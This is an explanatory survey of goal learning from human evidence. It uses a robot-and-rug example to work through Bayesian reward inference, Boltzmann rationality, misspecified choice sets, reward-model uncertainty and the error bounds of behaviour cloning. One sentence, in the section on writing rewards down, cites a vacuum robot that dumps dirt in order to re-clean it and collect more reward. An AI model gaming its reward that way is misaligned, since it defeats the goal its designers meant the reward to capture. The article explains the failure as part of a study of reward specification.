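# Learning goals from human demonstrations, preferences and corrections, compared with trial and error

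## What an agent does not know when it does not know the goal

Goal learning from human evidence is a branch of artificial intelligence and robotics in which a machine uses what people do and say to infer what they want. The evidence may be a person's demonstration of a task, a judgment that one result is better than another, a correction made while the machine works, or an answer to a question. The main alternative is to write the goal as a numerical score and have the machine raise that score by trial and error. This works well where a correct score exists, as in chess. But no one has such a score for much of what people want from machines, and without one, practice alone does not teach a machine what the goal is.

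### A robot, a rug and two routes

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions, such as a robot, a game player or a language model that uses tools. For example, a household robot may have to reach the far side of a room with a rug in the middle. The route across the rug takes 4 steps, 2 of them on the rug, and the route around it takes 6.

At each step the robot observes its situation, called the *state*, and picks an action. Its rule for picking actions is its *policy*. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) writes a policy as π(u | x), the probability of taking action u in state x, so a policy may always pick the same action in a given state or pick among several with set probabilities. One complete run, with all its states and actions, is a *trajectory*. The number of steps in a task is its *horizon*, which here is never more than 6.

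A *reward function* is a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves the goal. In the example each step costs 1, and each step on the rug costs a further w, where w stands for how much the owner minds having a robot on the rug. The total reward of a trajectory is its *return*. Crossing the rug has a return of −(4 + 2w), and walking around has a return of −6 whatever w is. (Textbooks usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Over six steps that changes little, and the example leaves it out.)

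The robot does not know w. It assigns a probability of one half to an owner who does not care (w = 0) and one half to an owner who cares a lot (w = 3).

| Route | Return if w = 0 | Return if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short, over the rug | −4 | −10 |
| Around the rug | −6 | −6 |

With w = 0 the short route is better by 2, and with w = 3 the way around is better by 4. The two routes tie at w = 1, so the robot could choose correctly if it learned only whether w is above or below 1. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) presents a questioning method based on the same idea, and reports that rough bounds on a reward function are often enough to find a good or even an optimal policy.

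*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. The agent acts, observes the next state and the reward, adjusts its policy and acts again. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the method needs no prior knowledge of how the environment works. It does need a reward, which in their definition is a number the agent receives at every step that measures how well it is doing. The robot in the example can count its own steps, but it receives no reward signal for the rug.

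### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the goal

Suppose the robot takes each route a hundred times. If it was unsure at the start how long the routes were, or how often its wheels slip on the floorboards, it will be close to certain by the end, but its probabilities for w will still be one half each.

When the robot crosses the rug, it senses four steps, two of them on something soft, and these readings are equally likely whether w is 0 or 3. Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not change the odds between them, so the robot could not tell which value is right even after a hundred crossings. Better sensors would not help, because they would only give the robot more facts about the rug. A camera might show it that its wheels flatten the pile and leave dirt behind, but not how much the owner minds flattened pile.

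*Goal uncertainty* is uncertainty about which reward function is right, not about how the world works. Formal models represent the two separately. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot build with blocks towards a target shape. One part of the model gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. A separate parameter, θ, determines the reward function, and only the human observes it. In the rug example, θ is w. A robot could know the probabilities of the next states exactly and still not know which shape to build.

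Reinforcement learning theory also studies agents that cannot always see their rewards. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states and actions, transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study an extension in which a "monitor" shows the agent either the true reward or nothing. In their example, a human supervisor gives rewards and then leaves the room. The task has not changed, since the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the agent no longer receives any.

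If even one reward stays hidden permanently, the agent faces a set of possible worlds with identical transitions but different rewards, and it cannot learn from any amount of experience which one it is in. Kazemipour and colleagues call such a problem unsolvable, meaning that reaching the best policy cannot be guaranteed. The two versions of the rug room, w = 0 and w = 3, form such a set. Their algorithm can still guarantee the best policy for the worst world in the set. In the rug room, that policy is to always walk around the rug, even if the owner would not mind the agent crossing it.

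A hidden reward is different from a rare one, though the two are easy to confuse. In chess the reward comes only at the end of the game, and an agent may have to play many games before it can tell which moves earned it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that an agent with rare rewards still observes every one of them, even though most are zero, so persistence helps. Persistence doesn't help the robot on the rug, because its reward is hidden. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" when its rewards are never observable.

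An agent can also use this distinction to decide where to look for missing information. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined language-model agents that use tools to handle customer requests. One customer wants to move to a later flight. An agent that only asks questions learns what the customer means by "later", but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. An agent that only consults the database finds all the available flights but books the wrong one, because no database records what the customer means by "later". Li and colleagues classified 19,022 individual steps from a benchmark of such tasks and found that the missing information was about the world in 89.1% of them and about the user in 10.9%. These proportions are specific to customer service, where company records hold most of the relevant information, and they do not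 reflect how much harm a wrong guess would do. Still, they give a reason to doubt that an unsure agent should always ask a person.

Their method for telling the two apart carries over to the rug. The agent drafts several readings of what the user wants and works out, for each reading, how probable each next action would be. The overall uncertainty about the next action, measured as entropy, then splits exactly into two parts:

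uncertainty about the action = disagreement between the readings + average uncertainty within each reading

Once the robot has counted its steps, it is certain that the short route is best if w = 0 and that the way around is best if w = 3. Averaging these two readings gives an even split between the routes, which has 1 bit of entropy. All of that entropy comes from disagreement between the readings, so the robot has nothing left to look up. If it didn't yet know the step counts, it would be unsure of the best route even with w fixed, and a walk would be worth taking. When both kinds of uncertainty are large, Li and colleagues have the agent first resolve what the user wants, since that may affect which facts are worth checking.

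All of this assumes that w exists. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the assumption openly. It says that designers can be unsure how the world works because they lack data or lack the time to write down what they know, but it attributes uncertainty about the reward to lack of time alone, on the premise that people could in principle specify their own preferences if they had long enough. *The Specification Trap* (2025) disputes this premise, arguing that not knowing which utility function a person has differs from not knowing whether they have one. The objection applies to the rug example, where a robot that divides its belief between w = 0 and w = 3 gives no probability to an owner who has never formed a view, or whose view shifts with mood and company. No later evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Adding hypotheses, such as that w is high on wet days,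 allows for more kinds of owner, but each added hypothesis is still a reward function. Most methods in this field work within this limitation.

### What a score or a reaction would change

If a display showed the robot the correct return after each trip, one crossing would read −4 or −10 and settle w, leaving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Board games provide such a score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) notes that the rules of chess supply the reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and that programs that play against themselves have used it to surpass the best human players. Sometimes an agent must give up reward to see its score. One of the small worlds in *Beyond Optimism* contains a button that switches the monitor on, and the agent loses reward for as long as the monitor runs. Pressing the button is a poor move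 in itself, but the agent has to do it to learn the best policy.

But someone has to produce the score, and it has to be correct. Regan and Boutilier call the assumption that reward is observable "a convenient fiction" of the reinforcement learning literature, which holds only where success is simple and can be defined objectively. A display in the rug room would show the right number only if whoever programmed it already knew w.

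An owner who reacts would also help. If the owner frowns whenever the robot rolls onto the rug, a crossing now gives the robot information about w, because the owner's reaction depends on w. Jiang and Singh, with a co-author at Google, studied this sort of arrangement, which they called repeated inverse reinforcement learning. The agent performs a series of tasks on a person's behalf, and each time it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person demonstrates what to do instead. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low. If the owner finds the robot on the rug and leads it around the edge, the robot learns more about w than it would from a hundred crossings in an empty house. How far the robot should adjust its probabilities depends on how reliably owners react, because an owner who stays silent may not mind or may not have been looking.

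### Why designers do not simply write the reward down

If only one number is unknown, the owner can type it in, but Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why this fails for larger tasks. First, people find it very hard to turn "good" and "bad" into precise quantities. Second, a full reward function needs such a quantity for every state and action. Third, people confuse what a state is worth in itself with what it leads to. An owner asked to score the robot's first step off the rug might score it highly because the far side of the room is now close, even though the return already counts the rest of the journey separately.

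The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where a designer would have to list every behaviour that matters on the road and weight each one, down to how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Omissions from the list are dangerous because an agent trained to maximise a score will use whatever the score permits. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

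Engineers have estimated the reward for route planning from travellers' behaviour at full commercial scale. Travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, but few could say exactly how much each matters to them. Rawat and Rust describe how a team working with Google Maps data inferred these preferences from 110 million trips. The resulting reward function had 360 million parameters, and using it to recommend routes improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Nobody could have set that many parameters by hand, though the model's size does not show that all of them were needed.

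What people can supply in place of a finished reward function comes in several forms:

- A *demonstration* is a run of the task by a person or another expert, as when the owner walks around the rug while the robot records the path.
- A *comparison* is a statement that one behaviour is preferred to another, for instance that yesterday's trip around the rug was better than today's trip across it.
- A *correction* is a change that a person makes to what the agent is doing or has done, whether by pushing it off the rug, stopping it, editing its work or objecting in words.
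- An *answer* responds to a question that the agent chose to put, such as "Does a step on the rug cost you more than 1?", which Regan and Boutilier would call a bound query and which needs only a yes or a no.

### Where the idea came from

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that suits a given reward function. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) proposed the reverse, inferring the reward function from behaviour. Two years later, Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defining the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Two of their three algorithms require the expert's whole policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. According to Rawat and Rust, they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents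 that behave successfully in a particular domain. For the second purpose they could have copied the expert's policy directly, but they preferred the reward function because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They acknowledged, however, that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

Economists had independently developed much the same mathematics. In dynamic discrete choice, a field that Rawat and Rust trace to work of the 1970s and 1980s, researchers infer people's preferences from sequences of choices, mainly to predict how those people would act under conditions that have not yet occurred. One study estimated what Danish households want from their cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new vehicles, then used the estimates to predict what they would buy if the tax were lowered.

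## Turning a human choice into evidence about the goal

Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption, called the *human model*, about how the two are linked. The robot can learn about w from seeing an owner walk around the rug only if it assumes that owners who care about the rug are more likely to walk around it than owners who don't.

### Reading behaviour as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a single model of human behaviour that covers many kinds of signal. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options. Each option maps to a robot behaviour that a reward function can score, and they assume that people choose higher-scoring options more often. A choice that fits this description is *reward-rational*.

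The mapping is there because a reward function scores trajectories, and most of what people do around a robot is not a trajectory. The sentence "Avoid the rug" has no return, but the trajectories that obey it do. Jeon and colleagues call the mapping a grounding function, and work out the options and the mapping for each type of signal:

| Signal | Options | Robot behaviour that each option stands for |
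|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That same trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That same trajectory |
| Correction by a push | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the point it was pushed to |
| Switching off | Pressing the button, or leaving it alone | If pressed, the trajectory so far and then standing still; if not, the whole planned trajectory |
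| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | All the trajectories that obey the instruction, each equally likely |

A comparison shows the person explicit options, whereas a demonstration leaves the options implicit. The person demonstrating can therefore choose from far more trajectories than anyone could display, but the robot has to infer what the options were.

What a person's choice means also depends on the options they passed over. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But a person who wanted that could have said "Stay still", and a robot that takes this into account will conclude that it should probably go somewhere.

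The same method applies to evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet lies on a convenient route and shows no wear, people have probably been walking around it. The options in this case are the states the room could have been in when the robot arrived, and each state represents the past behaviour that would have produced it. The robot can also treat a reward function that a designer wrote by hand as a choice. It takes the function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and stays unsure about other situations. Jeon and colleagues had to alter the original methods for learning from being switched off, from praise and punishment, and from the state of the room to fit them into the framework, and they don't expect it to cover every kind of feedback.

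### From a walk to a probability

The *Boltzmann* formula gives "more often" an exact meaning:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person chose, and ψ(c) is the trajectory it stands for. The function r is a candidate for the person's reward function, and r(ψ(c)) is the trajectory's return under r. β sets how reliably the person picks the better option, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the set, including c, so the probabilities add up to 1. If an option stands for several trajectories, as an instruction does, the formula uses their average return. A person who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*.

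Suppose the owner walks around the rug, and the robot assumes that the owner had the same two routes and that β = 1. An owner with w = 0 gives up 2 by walking around, and the probability of doing so is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.119. An owner with w = 3 gains 4 by walking around, and the probability is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻⁶) = 0.982. These probabilities are the *likelihoods* of the walk under the two values of w.

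Bayes' rule combines them with what the robot believed beforehand:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) · P(r′)

P(r) is the *prior*, the probability the robot gave to r before it saw the choice. P(r | c) is the *posterior*, the probability it gives to r afterwards. The sum is over all candidate reward functions r′, which in the rug room are w = 0 and w = 3. The posterior for w = 3 is therefore (0.982 × 0.5) / (0.982 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 0.89.

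| | w = 0 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of walking around, β = 1 | 0.119 | 0.982 |
| Posterior, β = 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood of walking around, β = 0.2 | 0.401 | 0.690 |
| Posterior, β = 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

If the owner had crossed the rug instead, the probability of w = 3 would have fallen to 0.02. Crossing is stronger evidence than walking around because it would be a bigger mistake. An owner with w = 3 loses 4 by crossing, while an owner with w = 0 loses only 2 by walking around.

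The robot can add further evidence by multiplying in its likelihood. If the owner later compares the two trips and prefers the one around the rug, and that answer has the same likelihoods as the walk, the posterior rises from 0.89 to 0.99. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) writes the rule for a robot arm as a product of three likelihoods, one for each kind of evidence in its title. The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed. If the owner walks around the rug every morning out of habit, the robot does not get fresh evidence each time.

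### What β stands for and where it comes from

At β = 0, the person picks at random and the robot learns nothing from the choice. As β rises, the person picks the best option more reliably. Each extra unit of return makes an option about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at β = 1, but only about 1.2 times as likely at β = 0.2. At β = 0.2, the owner would have to walk around the rug four times to change the robot's belief about the goal as much as one walk does at β = 1.

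β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. If the designers doubled every reward in the rug room and halved β, all the probabilities would stay the same. So a value that suits one task may be badly wrong for another.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. If an observer knows only how far a person falls short of the best return on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that fits this shortfall and requires no other assumptions about the person (formally, it has the highest entropy). Each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. An owner with w = 0 loses an average of 0.24 per trip at β = 1 and 0.80 at β = 0.2, compared with 1 when choosing by coin toss. The derivation makes the formula a reasonable default, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes follow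 this pattern.

Many researchers have left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of signal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated it instead. They gave people a known reward function to pursue, recorded the choices people made, and picked the β that made those choices most probable. In the rug room, someone could ask the owner to pretend not to care about the rug and to cross as quickly as possible. If the owner still took the long way on 8 of 20 trips, the best-fitting β would be 0.2.

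Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people steering through a small grid world, a map of squares on a screen. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers fitted β on four of these functions and tested it on the fifth. For demonstrations, where the controls were deliberately slippery, a fitted β gave better results than a default of 1. For comparisons it made little difference, because people answered almost perfectly. The sample is small, but the result supports using a separate β for each kind of signal. The method's main weakness is that it needs people to adopt a goal that isn't theirs. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a robot could also estimate β from ordinary behaviour while allowing for every reward function the person might have.

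If β has to be a guess, they advise guessing low. Suppose the owner doesn't mind the rug (w = 0) but absent-mindedly walks around it. A robot that assumes β = 0.2 still gives w = 0 a probability of 0.37. That probability drops to 0.11 with β = 1, and to about 0.002 with β = 3. In general, when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. Guessing too low does less harm. If the person never errs, the true reward function still fits the evidence as well as any other, and the robot just takes longer to become confident.

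An infinite β turns probabilities into hard constraints. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to express demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as constraints of one form, in which the behaviour the person chose must have at least as high a return as the alternative. For the owner's walk this means −6 ≥ −(4 + 2w), or w ≥ 1, with the two routes tied at w = 1. Constraints are easy to compute with, but a single careless walk would permanently rule out w = 0.

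### What else the person could have done

Suppose a heavy box was blocking the short route when the owner walked around. Walking around was then the only option, so its likelihood is 1 whether w is 0 or 3, and the posterior stays at 0.50. A robot that failed to notice the box would still raise the posterior to 0.89, even though it saw the walk correctly and used the right β, because it would wrongly assume that the owner could have taken the short route.

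Test cases in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) use the same contrast. In two versions of a story, a person walks through the same rooms to the same Chinese restaurant, but in one version the Japanese restaurant is closed. The choice can show that the person preferred Chinese food to Japanese only when the Japanese restaurant is open.

A person may also overlook an option that was physically there. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

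Freedman and colleagues then simulated people and robots in grid worlds containing lava, and gave the robots various wrong assumptions about which routes the person could have taken. These errors usually did no harm, because the robot's beliefs did not shift enough to change its plan. They did the most harm when the robot assumed that the person could take the best route, which was in fact unavailable, and also overlooked some routes that were available. In one such case, the person had only bad routes and took the least bad. Every route the robot assumed was available was better than that one, so the robot inferred that the person liked long walks through lava, which was the opposite of the truth.

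They suggest erring towards a larger assumed set, which makes this worst case less likely but doesn't rule it out. The robot that missed the box also assumed too large a set, and if w is really 0, its estimate has moved away from the truth.

### When the sums are too large

With two routes and two values of w, the update is easy to do on paper, but larger tasks make both sums unmanageable. A robot with 4 possible moves at each of 20 steps has over a trillion trajectories to add up in the Boltzmann formula. The sum over reward functions grows even faster. If each of the 360 million parameters in the Google Maps reward function had two possible values, the number of candidates would have over 100 million digits. Exact updating is still possible for small problems, and Ghosal and colleagues managed it by limiting the reward function to 1,000 possible settings.

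One way to shorten the sum over trajectories is to compare the person's choice with a few alternatives instead of all of them. Mehta and Losey make copies of a demonstrated path, bend each one slightly at random, and train the robot to score the original above the copies. In the rug room, some copies of the owner's walk would clip the edge of the rug, so they would still give information about w, though the copies might never include the straight crossing.

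The standard way to estimate the sum over reward functions is sampling. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) moves from one candidate reward function to another, spending time on each in proportion to its posterior probability. A few hundred or a few thousand samples then stand in for the full posterior. But each sample needs a new round of planning, as *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) points out, because the robot can't tell how probable an action is under a reward function until it knows what the action leads to. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also restarted the sampler from scratch after every new demonstration.

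Newer methods avoid most of the planning by working backwards from *Q-values* to rewards. The Q-value of an action is the return that follows if the person takes it and then acts as well as possible. Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the whole task, but the reward for a step is simply its Q-value minus the best Q-value available after it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) therefore infers a posterior over Q-values. It also replaces sampling with *variational inference*, which assumes that the posterior has a simple shape, here a multidimensional bell curve, and adjusts that shape until it fits.

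They checked the result on 100 small grid worlds where slow, careful sampling could supply a reference answer. If a method estimates uncertainty correctly, its 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. Their intervals contained it in 90% of cases and the sampler's in 89%, but an earlier variational method's did in only 52%. That method kept a single estimate of the Q-values, so it greatly understated the uncertainty in the rewards. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had also found the earlier method's uncertainty unreliable.

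The method of Bajgar and colleagues was also the first of its kind to learn from raw pixels. In the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, it scored close to a leading method that does not compute a posterior. The demonstrations came from a trained program built to be Boltzmann-rational, so the experiment shows that the computation scales but does not test whether Boltzmann rationality describes human choices.

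The option that takes the least computation is to keep only the reward function that fits best. In the rug room, that means acting as if w = 3 and ignoring the remaining 0.11 probability. Bajgar and colleagues write that most inverse reinforcement learning used at real-world scale works this way. This concerns them because demonstrations are limited and because several reward functions may fit equally well however many demonstrations there are. Language models have the same problem. Developers usually train them with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons to score answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that the standard version gives each answer one score, with no indication of how uncertain that score is.

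The most common remedy is an *ensemble*, several reward models trained on the same evidence from different random starting points. Mehta and Losey use three, and their robot treats the ranking of two trajectories as settled only when all three models rank them the same way. To save computing, developers often share one large language model among the members and train only a small separate scoring part for each. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes an alternative that needs less computing, which is to compute a bell-shaped posterior for only the last layer of a single network.

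Agreement among the models in an ensemble is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share a mistake. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) calls disagreement the visible part of a model's uncertainty and also measures an invisible part. That work concerns language models' predictions of text, but disagreement also fails to reveal shared mistakes in an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons.

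### Goals written in words

Everything so far assumes that someone has listed the candidate reward functions, or at least the quantities they depend on. Language models can now write the list during the interaction. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built a robot arm that helps a person steering it with a joystick. A language model proposes goals, such as "open the oven", from a description of the scene. The system then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the goals whose motions match the person's joystick movements. The language model periodically revises the list, so "put food in the oven" may appear once the oven is open. In a study with 12 people, the system reduced the time they spent steering.

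Fu and colleagues can calculate a likelihood from the joystick input, while other systems get one from a language model. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, then assesses how well each prediction matches what the person did. Using what the language model has learned about human behavior in place of the Boltzmann formula removes the need to choose a β, but it also leaves no explicit formula to check.

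In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy depends on having the right goal among the candidates. Their system has a language model compare candidate goals two at a time, then ranks them by wins and losses. On 30 multiple-choice questions, it picked the right answer every time when that answer was guaranteed to be a candidate. When the language model had to come up with the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for simpler methods that didn't rank goals. Weighing the candidates better can't help if the right goal isn't among them. Fu and colleagues allow for this by having the robot stop helping and hand back full control if the person's movements fit none of the listed goals.

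## Learning from demonstrations: copying the actions or inferring the goal

A robot with a recording of the owner's walk around the rug can use it in two ways. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the owner's action in each state, without estimating w. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) estimates w and then uses it to plan a route. Cloning is simpler and more common. IRL usually needs a model of the room or a place to practise, but its estimate of w can still be useful when the room changes.

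### How cloning works

Cloning turns a demonstration into labelled examples, one per step, each pairing a state with the action the expert took there. The owner's walk supplies six. The designer chooses a class of policies, usually a neural network with adjustable weights, and training searches that class for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study the version that most practitioners use:

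minimise Σ log(1 / π(a | x))

The sum runs over every recorded state x and the action a that the expert took in it. This quantity is the *log loss*. A policy that gives each of the owner's six actions a probability of 0.99 has a log loss of 0.06, while one that picks among four directions at random has one of 8.3. Language models learn to predict text with the same objective, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. The formula contains no reward, and the expert doesn't have to be good at the task.

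### How small errors grow

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will receive the same kind of inputs in use as in training. Cloning breaks this assumption because the policy's own actions determine which state comes next. If the cloned robot drifts to the right at its second step, one wheel ends up on the rug. The recording contains no such state, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake there.

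If a policy makes an error on 1% of steps, 94% of 6-step runs are error-free, but only 37% of 100-step runs are. The effect of an error depends on whether the policy recovers. If it never does, every later step is lost too. The average loss is then about half a step in a 10-step task and about 2 steps in a 20-step task, so doubling the task length nearly quadruples the loss.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound for tasks in which each step costs between 0 and 1:

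learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + H²ε

H is the horizon, and ε is the learner's error rate in the states that the expert visits. One factor of H counts the steps at which an error can happen, and the other counts the steps that an error can affect. Cloning does perform this badly in some tasks. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost could be as high as 100, the maximum for any run, so the bound guarantees nothing.

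### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the action they would take.
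4. Add the labels to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

In the rug room, the owner would see the robot with one wheel on the rug and answer "turn left". The training data for the next policy would then include an example of how to get off the rug.

The number of rounds DAgger needs grows roughly in proportion to the horizon H. If the policy class can fit the expert's labels, at least one of the policies trained in these rounds has a low error rate ε in the states it visits. Its extra cost compared with the expert is at most uHε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a robot can easily recover from a mistake, such as clipping a rug, u is small. If a mistake may prevent it from finishing the task, as a fall down the stairs might, u can be as large as H, and DAgger's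 bound is no better than cloning's.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both. But DAgger takes more of the expert's time, since the expert has to label states from runs they did not control. Foster and colleagues note that this can be burdensome or infeasible, and that most practitioners still train on recorded demonstrations alone.

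### When cloning copes with long tasks

Foster and colleagues also showed that the H² in the classical bound is avoidable in many cases without any extra help from the expert. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, cloning with the log loss satisfies

expert's return − learner's return ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

The number of demonstrations is n, the number of policies in the class is |Π|, and the probability that the guarantee fails is δ. All returns lie between 0 and R. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner falls short by at most 14% of R, however many steps the task takes. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals the horizon H, and the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

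The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. The learner's run is identical to the expert's until they first disagree. The learner is therefore as likely to depart from the expert somewhere in its own run as it would be to disagree somewhere along the expert's run. The demonstrations provide evidence about the expert's runs. A run that departs from the expert's loses at most R.

This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, which held the error rate at 1% per step however long the run. Foster and colleagues instead limit the probability that a run contains an error, for a given number of demonstrations, so the error rate per step has to fall as runs get longer. For example, if 5% of 100-step runs contain an error, the rate per step is about 0.05%.

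The result holds only if the policy class contains the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies grows so fast with the horizon that the H² dependence returns, and DAgger can do better. Experts who vary their actions at random are also harder to copy. The shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many. In the worst case, the number needed again grows with the square of the horizon. Even methods that query the expert cannot avoid this in general.

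In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings need a more complex policy. The experts were neural networks with the same architecture as the learners, so the policy class was sure to contain the expert's policy, which is not guaranteed when the expert is human.

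Asking the expert can still help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct on the second step. A cloning method has to learn the rule, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction.

### Why continuous actions are harder

A robot's wheel speeds can take any value in a range, so a cloned policy almost never reproduces them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an example in which a learner gets closer to the right action as data accumulates but still has a 100% error rate when only exact matches count as correct. The bounds above depend on exact matches becoming likely, so they do not apply to continuous actions like these.

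When a learner copies an expert's actions, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the task looks easy. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is *stable*, which means that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, with or without the expert in control. For any learner that produces a smooth policy, either deterministic or with the same random noise in every state, the worst-case error when it acts for H steps is at least on the order of 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's own states, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. If the system is unstable without the expert's control and has enough dimensions, the factor is 2^H, and no method that uses only the recorded demonstrations can avoid it.

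A simplified version shows where the growth comes from. Let x be the robot's distance from the intended path, and let u be its steering action. At each step the distance becomes either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u. The expert knows which rule applies and steers to cancel the drift, but the learner can't tell from the demonstrations, because the expert was always on the path, where x = 0 and the two rules give the same result. If the learner steers by u = kx, each step multiplies the distance by 1.1 + k or by −1.1 + k. Whatever k is, one of these is at least 1.1 in size, so an error of one millimetre could grow to about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

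Simchowitz and colleagues also tested cloning on one of their stable systems. During training, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped their effects. Low prediction error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a cloned controller will work.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices in robotics can prevent this growth. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state, chooses several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. While a chunk runs, the system's stability shrinks any earlier error, and the policy cannot amplify it by reacting badly. With long enough chunks, the policy's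 error when it acts stays within a constant factor of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

This requires a system that is stable without feedback from the policy. Robot arms often qualify, because the policy only chooses target positions and a separate low-level controller moves the arm to them. In a simulated tool-hanging task, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while training the policy to predict longer sequences mattered much less. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without that kind of controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

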